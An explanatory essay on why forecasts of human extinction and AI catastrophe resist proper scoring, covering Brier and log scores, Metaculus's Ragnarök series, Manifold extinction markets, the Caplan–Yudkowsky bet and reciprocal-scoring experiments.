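# Why forecasts of human extinction and AI catastrophe cannot be properly scored

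## How forecasts are scored, and why extinction breaks the method

Metaculus is a website where volunteers assign probabilities to future events and earn points according to how those events turn out. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created it, and its users have forecast oil prices, unemployment figures, rocket launches and declarations of health emergencies. Some questions concern much later dates, such as *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which a user with the pseudonym jzima wrote in 2017. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had answered it, and their combined forecast was 1%. The question closes on 2 January 2100.

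People who forecast an election on the site will soon gain or lose points for it, and many of them have already been scored on hundreds of earlier questions. These scores are a large part of the reason to take their forecasts seriously. Nobody can gain points for correctly forecasting human extinction, or any AI catastrophe that leaves no survivors, because nobody would be left to award or receive them. How much this weakens the forecasts depends on how scoring works.

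### Scoring an ordinary question

Forecasters are scored only after a question is resolved, meaning that its outcome has been officially decided. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, a yes/no question resolves as Yes or No, or as Ambiguous if its wording has failed. The wording therefore has to specify in advance what counts as each outcome, and a question about extinction also has to define "human". *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a market on the betting site Manifold, uses Metaculus' definition. Humans are biological creatures descended by live birth from the humans of about the year 2000, or able to have viable offspring with them. AIs and emulated minds do not qualify. A single living human anywhere in the observable universe is enough for a No, provided the operators of Metaculus know of that person. Any human operator would also count, so no human operator could truthfully record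 a Yes.

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.64. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) instead adds up the squared differences for all possible outcomes, halves the total and makes it negative, which for a yes/no question gives the same number with the opposite sign.

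Some plausible scoring formulas reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Asked whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster says 17% and scores 0.72 on average, while someone who says 5% scores 0.80. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe.

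The Brier score is proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which, multiplied out and rearranged, is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects the uncertainty of the event itself. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) derives this term as the expected score of someone who knows the true probability. The other term, (p − q)², is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise.

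Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This score is also proper, and it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A wrong forecast at 99% scores −4.6 and a wrong forecast at 99.9% scores −6.9, but if the forecast is right, the extra confidence gains only 0.009. Metaculus says it prefers log scores because one of its main goals is forecasting "consequential tail events". Extinction is the most consequential of these, but nobody would be left to apply the penalty if it happened.

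Calibration is a property of a whole record of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, events they give a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten, and so on. Checking this requires many resolved questions, and even more when the probabilities are small.

### When a "yes" is worth less than a "no"

The proof that honesty pays rests on an assumption that is easy to overlook: a given score matters as much to the forecaster if the event happens as if it does not. Let w be the worth of a score after a "yes", relative to the same score after a "no". The forecaster now wants to minimise

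wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives wq(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, and so the best report is

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

For a forecaster who believes that extinction has a 10% chance, the best report is 10% when w = 1, about 1.1% when w = 0.1, and zero when w = 0. The reported odds are the believed odds multiplied by w. A reader who sees a forecast of 1.1% therefore cannot tell whether the forecaster believes 1.1%, or believes 10% and cares a tenth as much about a score after extinction.

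Changing the scoring rule does not help. Weighting the outcomes unequally has the same effect as holding a different belief, p, so under any proper rule the forecaster does best by reporting p. Metaculus' Baseline score, for example, rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Metaculus accepts no forecast below 0.1% on a yes/no question. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 10%, the calculation is as follows.

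| Reported chance of extinction | Score if humans survive | Score if they do not | Expected score, both outcomes counted | Expected score, extinction counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +85 | −232 | +53 | +76 |
| 1% | +99 | −564 | +32 | +89 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 | about 0 | +90 |

With both outcomes counted, the honest 10% wins easily. Once the losses after extinction drop out, the order reverses.

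Statisticians knew of the general problem long before forecasting websites existed. In a 1988 paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler compared three ways of eliciting a probability from an expert (lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes) and worked out which answer would maximise the expert's expected utility. If utility is linear in money, so that an extra dollar is worth the same however rich the expert is, all three methods recover the true belief. If it is not, and the expert also has another stake in the event, all three can distort the answer. For example, a homeowner estimating the risk of a fire may report too high a probability, because money is worth more to people who have just lost their house. If it is worth twice as much after a fire (w = 2), a belief of 10% becomes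 a report of 18%. Extinction is the extreme case in the opposite direction, because a reward has no value when nobody is left to receive it.

Prediction markets share this fault, and Kadane and Winkler found "particularly extreme results" in an example involving a market at equilibrium. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who buys a "yes" share at price x gains 1 − x if the event happens and loses x if it does not. If the trader believes the event has probability q and counts the gain at its worth w, the purchase is attractive only if wq(1 − x) exceeds (1 − q)x. This means x must be below wq / (wq + 1 − q), which is the same formula as for the distorted report. A trader who believes in a 10% chance of extinction and sets w at 0.1 will pay at most about one cent for the share, and one who sets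 w at zero will pay nothing. Both will bet against extinction at any higher price, which pushes the price down.

### Three obstacles

The formula captures only one of the troubles with extinction questions. There are three, and they harm forecasts in different ways.

One is that nobody is left to score a "yes". This drives w towards zero, and it is the only one of the three that pushes forecasts in a definite direction. But w need not reach zero. A Manifold user called jack, discussing the 2030 market, pointed out that it would resolve Yes if all humans had been uploaded into computers, since the criteria specify biological humans, and the winners could still collect. Metaculus also has questions on near extinction, the Ragnarök series, where a "yes" could leave up to 5% of humanity alive. Some forecasters might be among the survivors, though they probably wouldn't be checking their scores.

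Another problem is delay. The Metaculus question can't resolve "no" until 2100, and until then forecasters learn nothing about whether they were too high or too low. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe forecasting tournaments as misaligned with the subject, partly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range questions. The blogger Michael Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether it does.

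Delay does not by itself push a forecast up or down, because it shrinks the reward for both outcomes. If a question never resolves, every answer earns the same reward, so a forecaster has no more reason to say 0% than 50%. In *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant remarks that the best strategy on such a question is to answer 0%, but strictly that is true only if a "no" outcome is rewarded and a "yes" outcome is not. In markets, delay can keep a price too high. Suppose "yes" shares on extinction by 2100 trade at 10 cents and the true chance is 1%. Someone who bets on "no" puts down 90 cents to receive 99 cents on average, about 73 years later. Unless the market pays interest on the stake, that is a return of roughly 0.13% a year, and few people would tie up money for it.

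The remaining obstacle is that one outcome provides very little evidence about a small probability, which would be true even if someone survived every catastrophe to record the result and pay the forecasters on time. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and humanity survives. The first gave this outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.90, so survival favours the first by a ratio of 1.1. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the first a 52% chance of having been the better judge. It would take more than thirty independent questions of the same kind, all resolving No, to bring the ratio to twenty to one, and only one such question about humanity can be resolved at a time. The score is no more informative than the ratio, because if the real risk was 10%, the forecaster who said 1%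 would still get the better score nine times out of ten.

### The lowest possible number

Forecasters noticed the missing penalty early. In February 2021, a user called Linch warned readers of the effective altruism movement's forum against deferring to Metaculus on long-term questions. Linch was commenting on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by Tamay (2021), and quoted as evidence a remark from Metaculus's extinction question. The remark's anonymous writer recommended forecasting the lowest possible probability, because that would earn the most points if humanity survived, and nobody would care about the result if it went extinct. The writer called this a "pseudo humorous comment", but Linch thought that a fair number of forecasters took such comments quite seriously, or were flippant about these questions for other reasons.

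A user called Pablo replied the next day that the strategy makes little sense even for a cynic. By 2100 the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus will be gone, or the points will have stopped mattering, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the points. When another commenter, MichaelA, questioned the "almost certainly", Pablo estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100, a 1% chance that a given user is still alive, and a 15% chance that the user still cares if both hold, which multiply to roughly 1 in 10,000. Linch objected that users were somewhat more likely to be alive than that, because the large developments that would decide this are correlated.

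A small extension of the earlier formula can test both sides. Let a be the strength of a forecaster's care for accuracy as such, whatever happens, and let r be the value of points, which exist only if humanity survives. The forecaster minimises

a(p − q)² + r(1 − q)p².

The first term is the penalty for misreporting from the proof above. The second is the Brier score after survival, multiplied by the chance of survival. The solution is p = aq / (a + r(1 − q)), which is the earlier distorted report with w = a / (a + r).

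For a forecaster who believes 10% and cares about points as much as accuracy, the best report is 5.3%. It would fall to 1% only if points mattered ten times as much as accuracy. If points matter 1/10,000 as much as accuracy, in line with Pablo's estimate, the best report is 9.999%, which is practically the forecaster's true belief. Linch's objection changes little, because even if Pablo's figure were a hundred times too low, the best report would be 9.9%. The joke strategy makes sense for a forecaster who doesn't care about accuracy at all, and for questions that resolve in 2100, Pablo had the stronger argument.

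But if points in 2100 are worth almost nothing, forecasters also have almost no reason to work for them. Forecasting extinction carefully takes days or weeks of reading about pathogens, nuclear arsenals and AI. Linch had made this complaint elsewhere, in a comment that Dickens quotes, saying there is "no incentive to do well on those questions". A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy, but it doesn't make the effort worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo made the same objection to the points system that Metaculus used until late 2023. On many questions, users could gain points even by being maximally wrong, so they had reason to answer every question whether or not they had thought about it.

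The easiest way to answer every question is to copy the community median. Sempere and Lawsen judged that a newcomer who did this "with no thought" could reach the top 100 on Metaculus within a few months, and one of them was a top-50 forecaster there at the time. They add that copying makes the combined forecast slow to take in new information, because people who copy seldom come back to update. The incentive to copy is especially strong on extinction questions. Suppose the community says 1% and careful study would have led to 3%. By the formula (p − q)², copying worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0004. If the community says 50% and study would have led to 80%, copying worsens it by 0.09, more than two hundred times as much. This suggests that the main fault of the 2100 question is that it gives forecasters too little reward for effort, and nobody can tell from the scoring alone whether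 the resulting 1% is too low or too high.

Pablo conceded that points matter more over short horizons. A user who answers a question about extinction by 2030 can expect to be alive, on the site and still interested in the leaderboard if it resolves "no", so r is no longer negligible, while points for a "yes" are still worthless. For small probabilities, the formula divides the honest forecast by about 1 + r/a, which is two if points and accuracy matter equally and eleven if points matter ten times as much. Pablo was uneasy about discussing this tactic in public because it might give people the idea, and proposed treating it as a form of defection that should make its users feel bad.

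Metaculus's community prediction is a median weighted towards recent forecasts, which limits how far a minority entering very low numbers can move it. If a fifth of users enter 0.1% and everyone else is honest, the median, ignoring the weighting, drops from the 50th percentile of the honest forecasts to the 37.5th. A market price depends on how much money traders bet, and a few determined traders can bet a good deal. On Manifold's 2030 market, jack called the incentive for accuracy the "superpower" of prediction markets and said that on existential risk it turns "into a negative".

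## What forecasters did on Metaculus and Manifold

### The Ragnarök series

Linch and Pablo were commenting on a post by Tamay Besiroglu, who had begun the Ragnarök series on Metaculus in October 2018. His opening question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), resolves Yes if the number of humans, on Earth or elsewhere, falls by at least 10% in five years or less. Further questions are about the cause of such a catastrophe, if one occurs: nuclear war, AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change, a natural pandemic or something else. AI counts as the cause if the catastrophe results principally from the deployment of AI systems. In the last group of questions, forecasters estimate the chance that a catastrophe with a particular cause, if one occurs, reaches near extinction, defined as a population fall of at least 95% within 25 years.

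Survivors could score much of this. A 10% fall in population would leave more than seven billion people alive, and Metaculus might well still be running. But "at least 10%" also includes extinction. In early 2025 the community gave AI a 40% chance of being the cause if a catastrophe happened, and gave an AI catastrophe a 50% chance of reaching near extinction. Together, these put the chance that a catastrophe would be a near extinction caused by AI at about 20%. If points became worthless after a near extinction by AI but kept their full value after any other catastrophe, then by the formula for distorted reports, an honest 33% on the opening question would become 28%, a small distortion.

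The near-extinction questions have worse incentives. Metaculus will score the one about AI only if an AI catastrophe happens, and on the community's early-2025 figures the chance of that was 33% × 40%, or about 13%. Otherwise, a week of careful research earns no more than a guess. If the catastrophe happens and the question resolves "yes", at most about 400 million people will be alive to receive any points. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) also schedules the resolution for June 2101, but if a catastrophe began after mid-2076, its 25-year period would not be over by then.

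In October 2024, the median forecast on the question about AI and near extinction in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* was 68%, from 226 forecasters. People playing for points should have given a low probability, so this is fairly good evidence that few forecasters followed the joke strategy of entering the lowest possible number. However, points that may arrive in 2101 were a weak incentive anyway.

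### How well the answers fit together

Multiplying the three answers gives an implied probability of near extinction by AI.

| Date | 10% fall by 2100 | AI as the cause, given a 10% fall | 95% fall, given an AI catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% |
| Latest figures | 35% | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |

In the bottom row, the 35% dates from late October 2025, and the 25% comes from 468 forecasters on the question about AI as the cause in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018). The near-extinction forecast moved most, dropping from 68% to 22% by August 2025, according to the list of related forecasts beside Tamay's opening question, and then rising to 30%. Forecasters had no outcome to learn from in the meantime. New arguments may have persuaded them, or the newcomers may have been less worried, since the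 number of forecasters grew by about a third and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. For nuclear war the corresponding product is much smaller, about 0.4%. In mid-2025 forecasters on the same series gave nuclear war a 22% chance of being the cause, but they gave a nuclear catastrophe only a 5% chance of reaching near extinction.

The 6.6% from early 2025 seems to conflict with two other Metaculus forecasts of that time, roughly 1% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, mostly because the thresholds differ. A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people. In early 2025, 36 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million* gave a median of 30%. Multiplying this by 6.6% gives 2.0%, which matches the forecast for fewer than 5,000 survivors and is twice the forecast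 for extinction. The middle half of those 36 people ranged from 6.5% to 60%, so the result could easily have been 0.4% or 4%. Poor incentives could explain the twofold difference from the extinction forecast if forecasters cared as much about points as about accuracy, but with this much disagreement the difference hardly needs explaining.

The latest figures no longer conflict. By October 2025 the forecast for extinction after the population falls below 400 million was 22%, and 2.6% × 22% is about 0.6%. This is below the 1% that forecasters on jzima's question gave to extinction from all causes.

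The 6.6% may also owe something to the practice of multiplying medians. Three imaginary forecasters are enough to show the problem.

| Forecaster | 10% fall | AI as the cause | 95% fall | Own implied risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 90% | 3.6% |
| B | 33% | 10% | 50% | 1.7% |
| C | 60% | 75% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Median | 33% | 40% | 50% | 3.6% |

The medians of the three answers multiply to 6.6%, although nobody in the group believes the risk is above 4.5%. The real forecasters disagreed about as much as these three. In early 2025, a forecaster at the lower quartile on every question would have had an implied risk of 0.3%, and one at the upper quartile on every question would have had 34%.

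Different people also answer each question, and nothing forces their answers to agree. At one time the community's probabilities for the seven possible causes added up to 132%. Some of the excess could be because a century can contain more than one catastrophe, but if only one cause can be the principal one, scaling all seven down to total 100% reduces AI's share from 34% to 26%. On Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, the user jack multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of weak general AI to the death of the last survivors, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction by AI within the decade. At the time, Metaculus' forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1.4%. jack thought the true probability was even higher than 3.6%, because the five steps are correlated.

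A cleaner test compares two questions about extinction itself. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) concerns artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. In early 2025 the forecast was 7%. Forecasters also gave AGI about an even chance or better of arriving before 2030, so even if it could never arrive later, the implied risk of extinction was about 3.5%, against roughly 1% for the whole century on jzima's question. The two questions use the same threshold for extinction, so the threshold can't explain the gap. Forecasters can't collect a reward for a correct "yes" on either question, and this should if anything lower the answer more on the one that resolves sooner. The remaining explanations are the wording and the forecasters themselves. Only 142 people had answered the AGI question by October 2025, against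 about 1,800 for jzima's, and people who seek out questions about AGI may be the ones who worry about it. By then the AGI forecast had dropped to 2% and the gap had nearly closed.

### Forecasters with better records

Metaculus also calculated a forecast that gave more weight to people who had done well on earlier questions, typically many hundreds of them. Besiroglu's post listed these weighted forecasts as they stood on 24 September 2023.

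| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | not given |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |

If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding each. That comes to about 12% for a catastrophe and about 3.65% for near extinction. The text of the post gives 17% and 1.9%, which don't follow from this table. The 1.9% would fit the figures of June 2022, when AI's share of near extinction was 1.56%, so Besiroglu probably updated the table but not the text.

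The weighted forecasts are lower than the community's. In an early exchange under the post, when the community put the chance of a 10% fall at 24%, someone replying for Metaculus said the weighted forecast was lower, though above 14%. For an AI catastrophe, the weighted forecast is 6.16%. The community's forecast was 11% in October 2024 and 13% in early 2025, though the weighted figure is from a different date.

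Forecasters with good records may give lower numbers because they are better judges, in which case a reader should prefer those numbers. Another possible reason is habit. They earned their records mostly on questions that resolved soon, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen usually scores well, and this habit may mislead them on a question about an unprecedented technology. They may also care more than others about points, which would make the lowest possible number more tempting.

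The table allows a rough check on the suspicion about points. Dividing 3.39 by 6.16 shows that the weighted forecast gave an AI catastrophe a 55% chance of reaching near extinction. A forecaster trying to collect points would have gone much lower on that question, because few people would be left to collect them if the answer were "yes". The weighting seems to have lowered the chance of a catastrophe much more than its expected severity, which suggests a general scepticism about dramatic events. No resolved question can yet show whether this scepticism is good judgement or habit.

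### Extinction markets on Manifold

Traders on Manifold bet with a play currency called mana. A user with the pseudonym Scrooge McDuck, who has created several markets on AI disasters, wrote that the prices of extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's list of AI doom markets called them "mana-weighted polls".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety research who considers extinction by AI highly likely, tried to get round the missing reward for a "yes". He created a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, which Manifold is to cancel at the beginning of 2027, returning everyone's mana. Until then, gains and losses count towards a trader's balance, so someone who buys at 13 and sells at 20 has seven more units of mana to bet elsewhere. Traders can therefore profit from a "yes" position before the cancellation, but only by predicting what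 other traders will pay.

In early 2025 this market stood at 13%, while an ordinary market by a user called Martin Randall, on nearly the same question, stood at 5%. Poor incentives would produce a gap in this direction. If traders on the ordinary market really believed the probability was 13%, the 5% price would mean they valued a "yes" payment at about a third of a "no" payment. If incentives alone set the price, though, it would be close to zero. The long wait for payment probably keeps it higher. A trader who was certain of survival and bought "no" at 95 in early 2025 would make about 1% a year, and Scrooge McDuck notes that other investments return more.

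The gap has other explanations. People who share Yudkowsky's fears are more likely to come across his market. The market also never pays according to the truth, so nothing keeps its price close to the real risk. A trader should buy at 13% if other people will pay 15% next year, even if the real risk is 1% or 60%. Isolating the effect of the incentives would require two markets with the same wording and the same traders, one of which Manifold would cancel early.

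The prices of other markets also fit the incentive account poorly. In early 2025, ordinary markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%, as high as Yudkowsky's, although holders of "yes" can't collect on those either. Few people probably bother to correct these prices, which, read literally, would put almost all the danger before 2060. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* page for James Dillard, who created the market for 2100, showed it at 14% with 814 traders in about mid-2026. At that price, someone certain that humanity will survive would earn 0.2% a year by betting on survival. Metaculus users don't have to lock up a stake, and their forecast for extinction from any cause over the same period was 1%.

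jack's market on extinction from any cause before 2030 at one point traded below a market on extinction by AI alone, which is impossible if both prices are probabilities for the same period. jack blamed the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than the general event that includes it.

A lower death toll doesn't entirely solve the payment problem. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which requires all the deaths to fall within three months, stood at 5%. Survivors could in principle collect, but Yudkowsky objected in a comment that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. If so, the market would pay out only in the much narrower case where AI kills half a billion people and Manifold keeps operating.

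### Paying the pessimist in advance

A bet can reward someone for correctly predicting the end of the world if they are paid beforehand. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In the bet, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

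Let d be the probability of doom and r the annual real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Yudkowsky gains on average if the expected repayment, discounted over 13 years, is less than $100:

200(1 − d) / (1 + r)¹³ < 100,

which means that d must exceed 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

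An observer who doesn't know how much Yudkowsky prefers money now to money later can therefore infer very little about his beliefs from the bet. Caplan described the arrangement as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 invested doubles in 13 years.

Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. At a real interest rate of 2%, Caplan breaks even if the combined chance of doom and default is 35%, so he could have taken the bet with no fear of AI and considerable doubt that Yudkowsky would pay. One reader, Ted Sanders, thought the most important uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it. A pessimist could reassure the optimist by keeping $200 in reserve, but would then have $100 less to spend before the predicted end than without the bet.

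Yudkowsky cautioned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not be elected, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky thought it would be funny to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive.

In a later post, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan remarked that despite Yudkowsky's many followers, nobody else had tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn accepted one. The economist Scott Sumner had suggested a possible reason in a 2017 comment, wondering how the bet differed from any other loan and whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. Homeowners who expect doom can already borrow on those terms, and in 2017 they could do so at a real rate well below 5.5%.

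## Experiments on scoring forecasts without an outcome

Caplan could pay Yudkowsky in advance because they were betting with each other. A tournament organiser who wants careful forecasts from fifty people needs another way to reward them before the outcome is known. Researchers have therefore tried scoring each person's forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome.

### Reciprocal scoring

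In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a simple way to score forecasts without an outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups, which answer the same question but can't communicate with each other. The organiser then pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

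Forecasters can receive their scores within days, and the money is worth the same to them whether or not humanity later goes extinct. This solves the problems of delay and of having no reward for correctly predicting extinction. But forecasters are then trying to match other people, who may be wrong or lazy.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't confer, and each wins a large prize if all three answers match. If all three do the modelling and answer 500 million, nobody can gain by switching alone. But the same is true if all three answer 100 million or 0, and 0 takes the least work.

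Suppose that Anna always does the modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three does. Anyone who answers 0 is then certain to lose, so Bob and Charlie have to do the modelling too, and 500 million is the only answer that remains stable. This also requires everyone who does the modelling to reach the same answer, which is a strong assumption for a century of pandemics.

The example depends on a prize for unanimity. For real tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend paying by distance from a median, and one diligent person can't move a median. If Anna has eleven teammates who all answer 0, her team's median is 0, and the other team earns the most by answering 0 as well. Something else has to rule out the lazy answers, and in their more general model it is that forecasters care at least a little about the truth. A forecaster's payoff is

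−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here f is the forecast, θ is the true value and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. α is the weight the forecaster puts on being right, π is the size of the prize for being close to the others, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster's research produces an estimate whose error averages zero and is independent of everyone else's. The variance of the error is 1/e, so more effort tends to make the error smaller.

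The best forecast is a weighted average of two guesses:

f = (α × best guess of θ + π × best guess of f̄) / (α + π).

If the other forecasters are honest, their errors cancel out and their average forecast, f̄, equals the true value, θ. The forecaster's own estimate is then the best guess of both, so reporting it honestly gives the best expected score.

The model also shows how a prize increases effort, which the Metaculus question about 2100 gives forecasters little reason to make. An honest forecaster who makes effort e expects to lose (α + π)/e from errors, plus the cost of the effort. If each unit of effort costs c, the best amount of effort is √((α + π)/c). For someone with α = 1, introducing a prize of π = 3 doubles the effort and halves the variance of the error.

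For extinction forecasts, the doubtful assumption is that forecasters' errors are independent. Forecasters tend to read the same few reports and arguments, and if those are misleading, the errors do not cancel out.

### A test with real outcomes

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, they recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and asked them to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, 1,284 participants remained.

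Karger and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to three groups. In the Brier group, the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions. In the control group, the researchers would draw the five winners at random.

| Group | People | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, five percentiles | Median time spent |
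|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. On the central forecasts, which were the main measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group.

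The secondary measure used five percentiles of each participant's forecast, from the 5th to the 95th, and the reciprocal group did worse on it than the Brier group (p = 0.03). This may be due to the measure rather than worse judgement. It adds up the squared distances of all five percentiles from the truth, so it favours people who place them close together, even if they are very uncertain. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the reciprocal group's median range (65,000 to 197,000) was wider than the Brier group's (74,000 to 158,000).

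The reciprocal group seems to have had little insight into how superforecasters think. Its median forecast for the Indian cases was about 122,000, further from the superforecasters' 75,000 than the control group's 117,000 was. Its members probably concluded that the best way to match a panel of experts was to forecast the outcome as well as they could.

That was a sensible strategy because the panel was trying to do the same. Karger and colleagues had promised prizes to the five superforecasters with the best Brier scores, so the forecasts that the reciprocal group had to match would themselves be scored against real outcomes within a month. The experiment did not test the situation in a tournament on extinction, where each group would be trying to match the other and neither would ever be scored against an outcome. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*,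 makes a similar criticism and adds that skilled forecasters might collude more effectively than Prolific participants.

Lehmann's review, updated in May 2025, covers more than 25 methods of this general kind and includes two recent experiments that bear on extinction forecasts. In one, Atanasov and colleagues (2025) studied forecasts of low-probability events. Compared with offering no reward for accuracy, scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did. Low-probability events are more like extinction than oil prices are, but the researchers still had to use events whose outcomes they could check.

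In the other experiment, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) measured effort directly. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one. They could draw a marble from the correct box as a clue if they first completed an unpaid task. People whose reward depended on other participants' answers did more of these tasks than people with no accuracy reward, but fewer than people betting on the actual box.

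Lehmann nevertheless concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any of the methods yet. Most of them are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay.

### Agreement about COVID-19 policies

In their second study, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams, each with about a dozen proven forecasters, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19. They also estimated, for each of eleven policies and two combinations of them, how many would die if the government adopted it immediately. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

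This shows that the method can give repeatable answers and that the rankings weren't mostly noise, but the rankings could still be wrong. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that he would not be very impressed even if the forecasters had matched the best scientific paper on the subject, because they could have found the paper and reported its results. Two teams could also agree because both had relied on the same paper.

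The forecasts of total deaths are more revealing, because Karger and colleagues could compare them with official figures. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters had excellent records and were looking at most 17 months ahead, yet most of their forecasts were too low.

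### When the whole panel leans the same way

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of extinction, but every panellist favours 2%. A forecaster who reports 2% gets a perfect score, while one who reports 10% receives a penalty of (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0064. If an observer could survive extinction and apply the Brier score to the outcome, the forecaster who reported 2% would do worse on average, by the same 0.0064.

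How long the error lasts depends on what the panellists privately believe and how much they care about the prize. If they all believe 10% but expect the others to say 2%, repeated rounds can correct it. Forecasters who care equally about the truth and the prize will first report 6%, by the weighted average above. When they learn that the other group's median was also 6%, they will report 8% in the next round, then 9%, approaching 10%. If they care only about the prize, they will stay at 2%. If they sincerely believe 2%, they will also keep reporting 2%, and the other group's median will seem to confirm it each round.

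In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues list rapid feedback as one of the main advantages of reciprocal scoring, since teams can learn within days how well they predicted each other's 25-year forecasts. But this feedback is about other people's opinions, so forecasters who share a mistake will become more confident in it. The report recommends trusting such scores only if they prove useful, for example by predicting outcomes that can be checked. It also proposes pairing each long-range question with a reciprocal one, and organisers later used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

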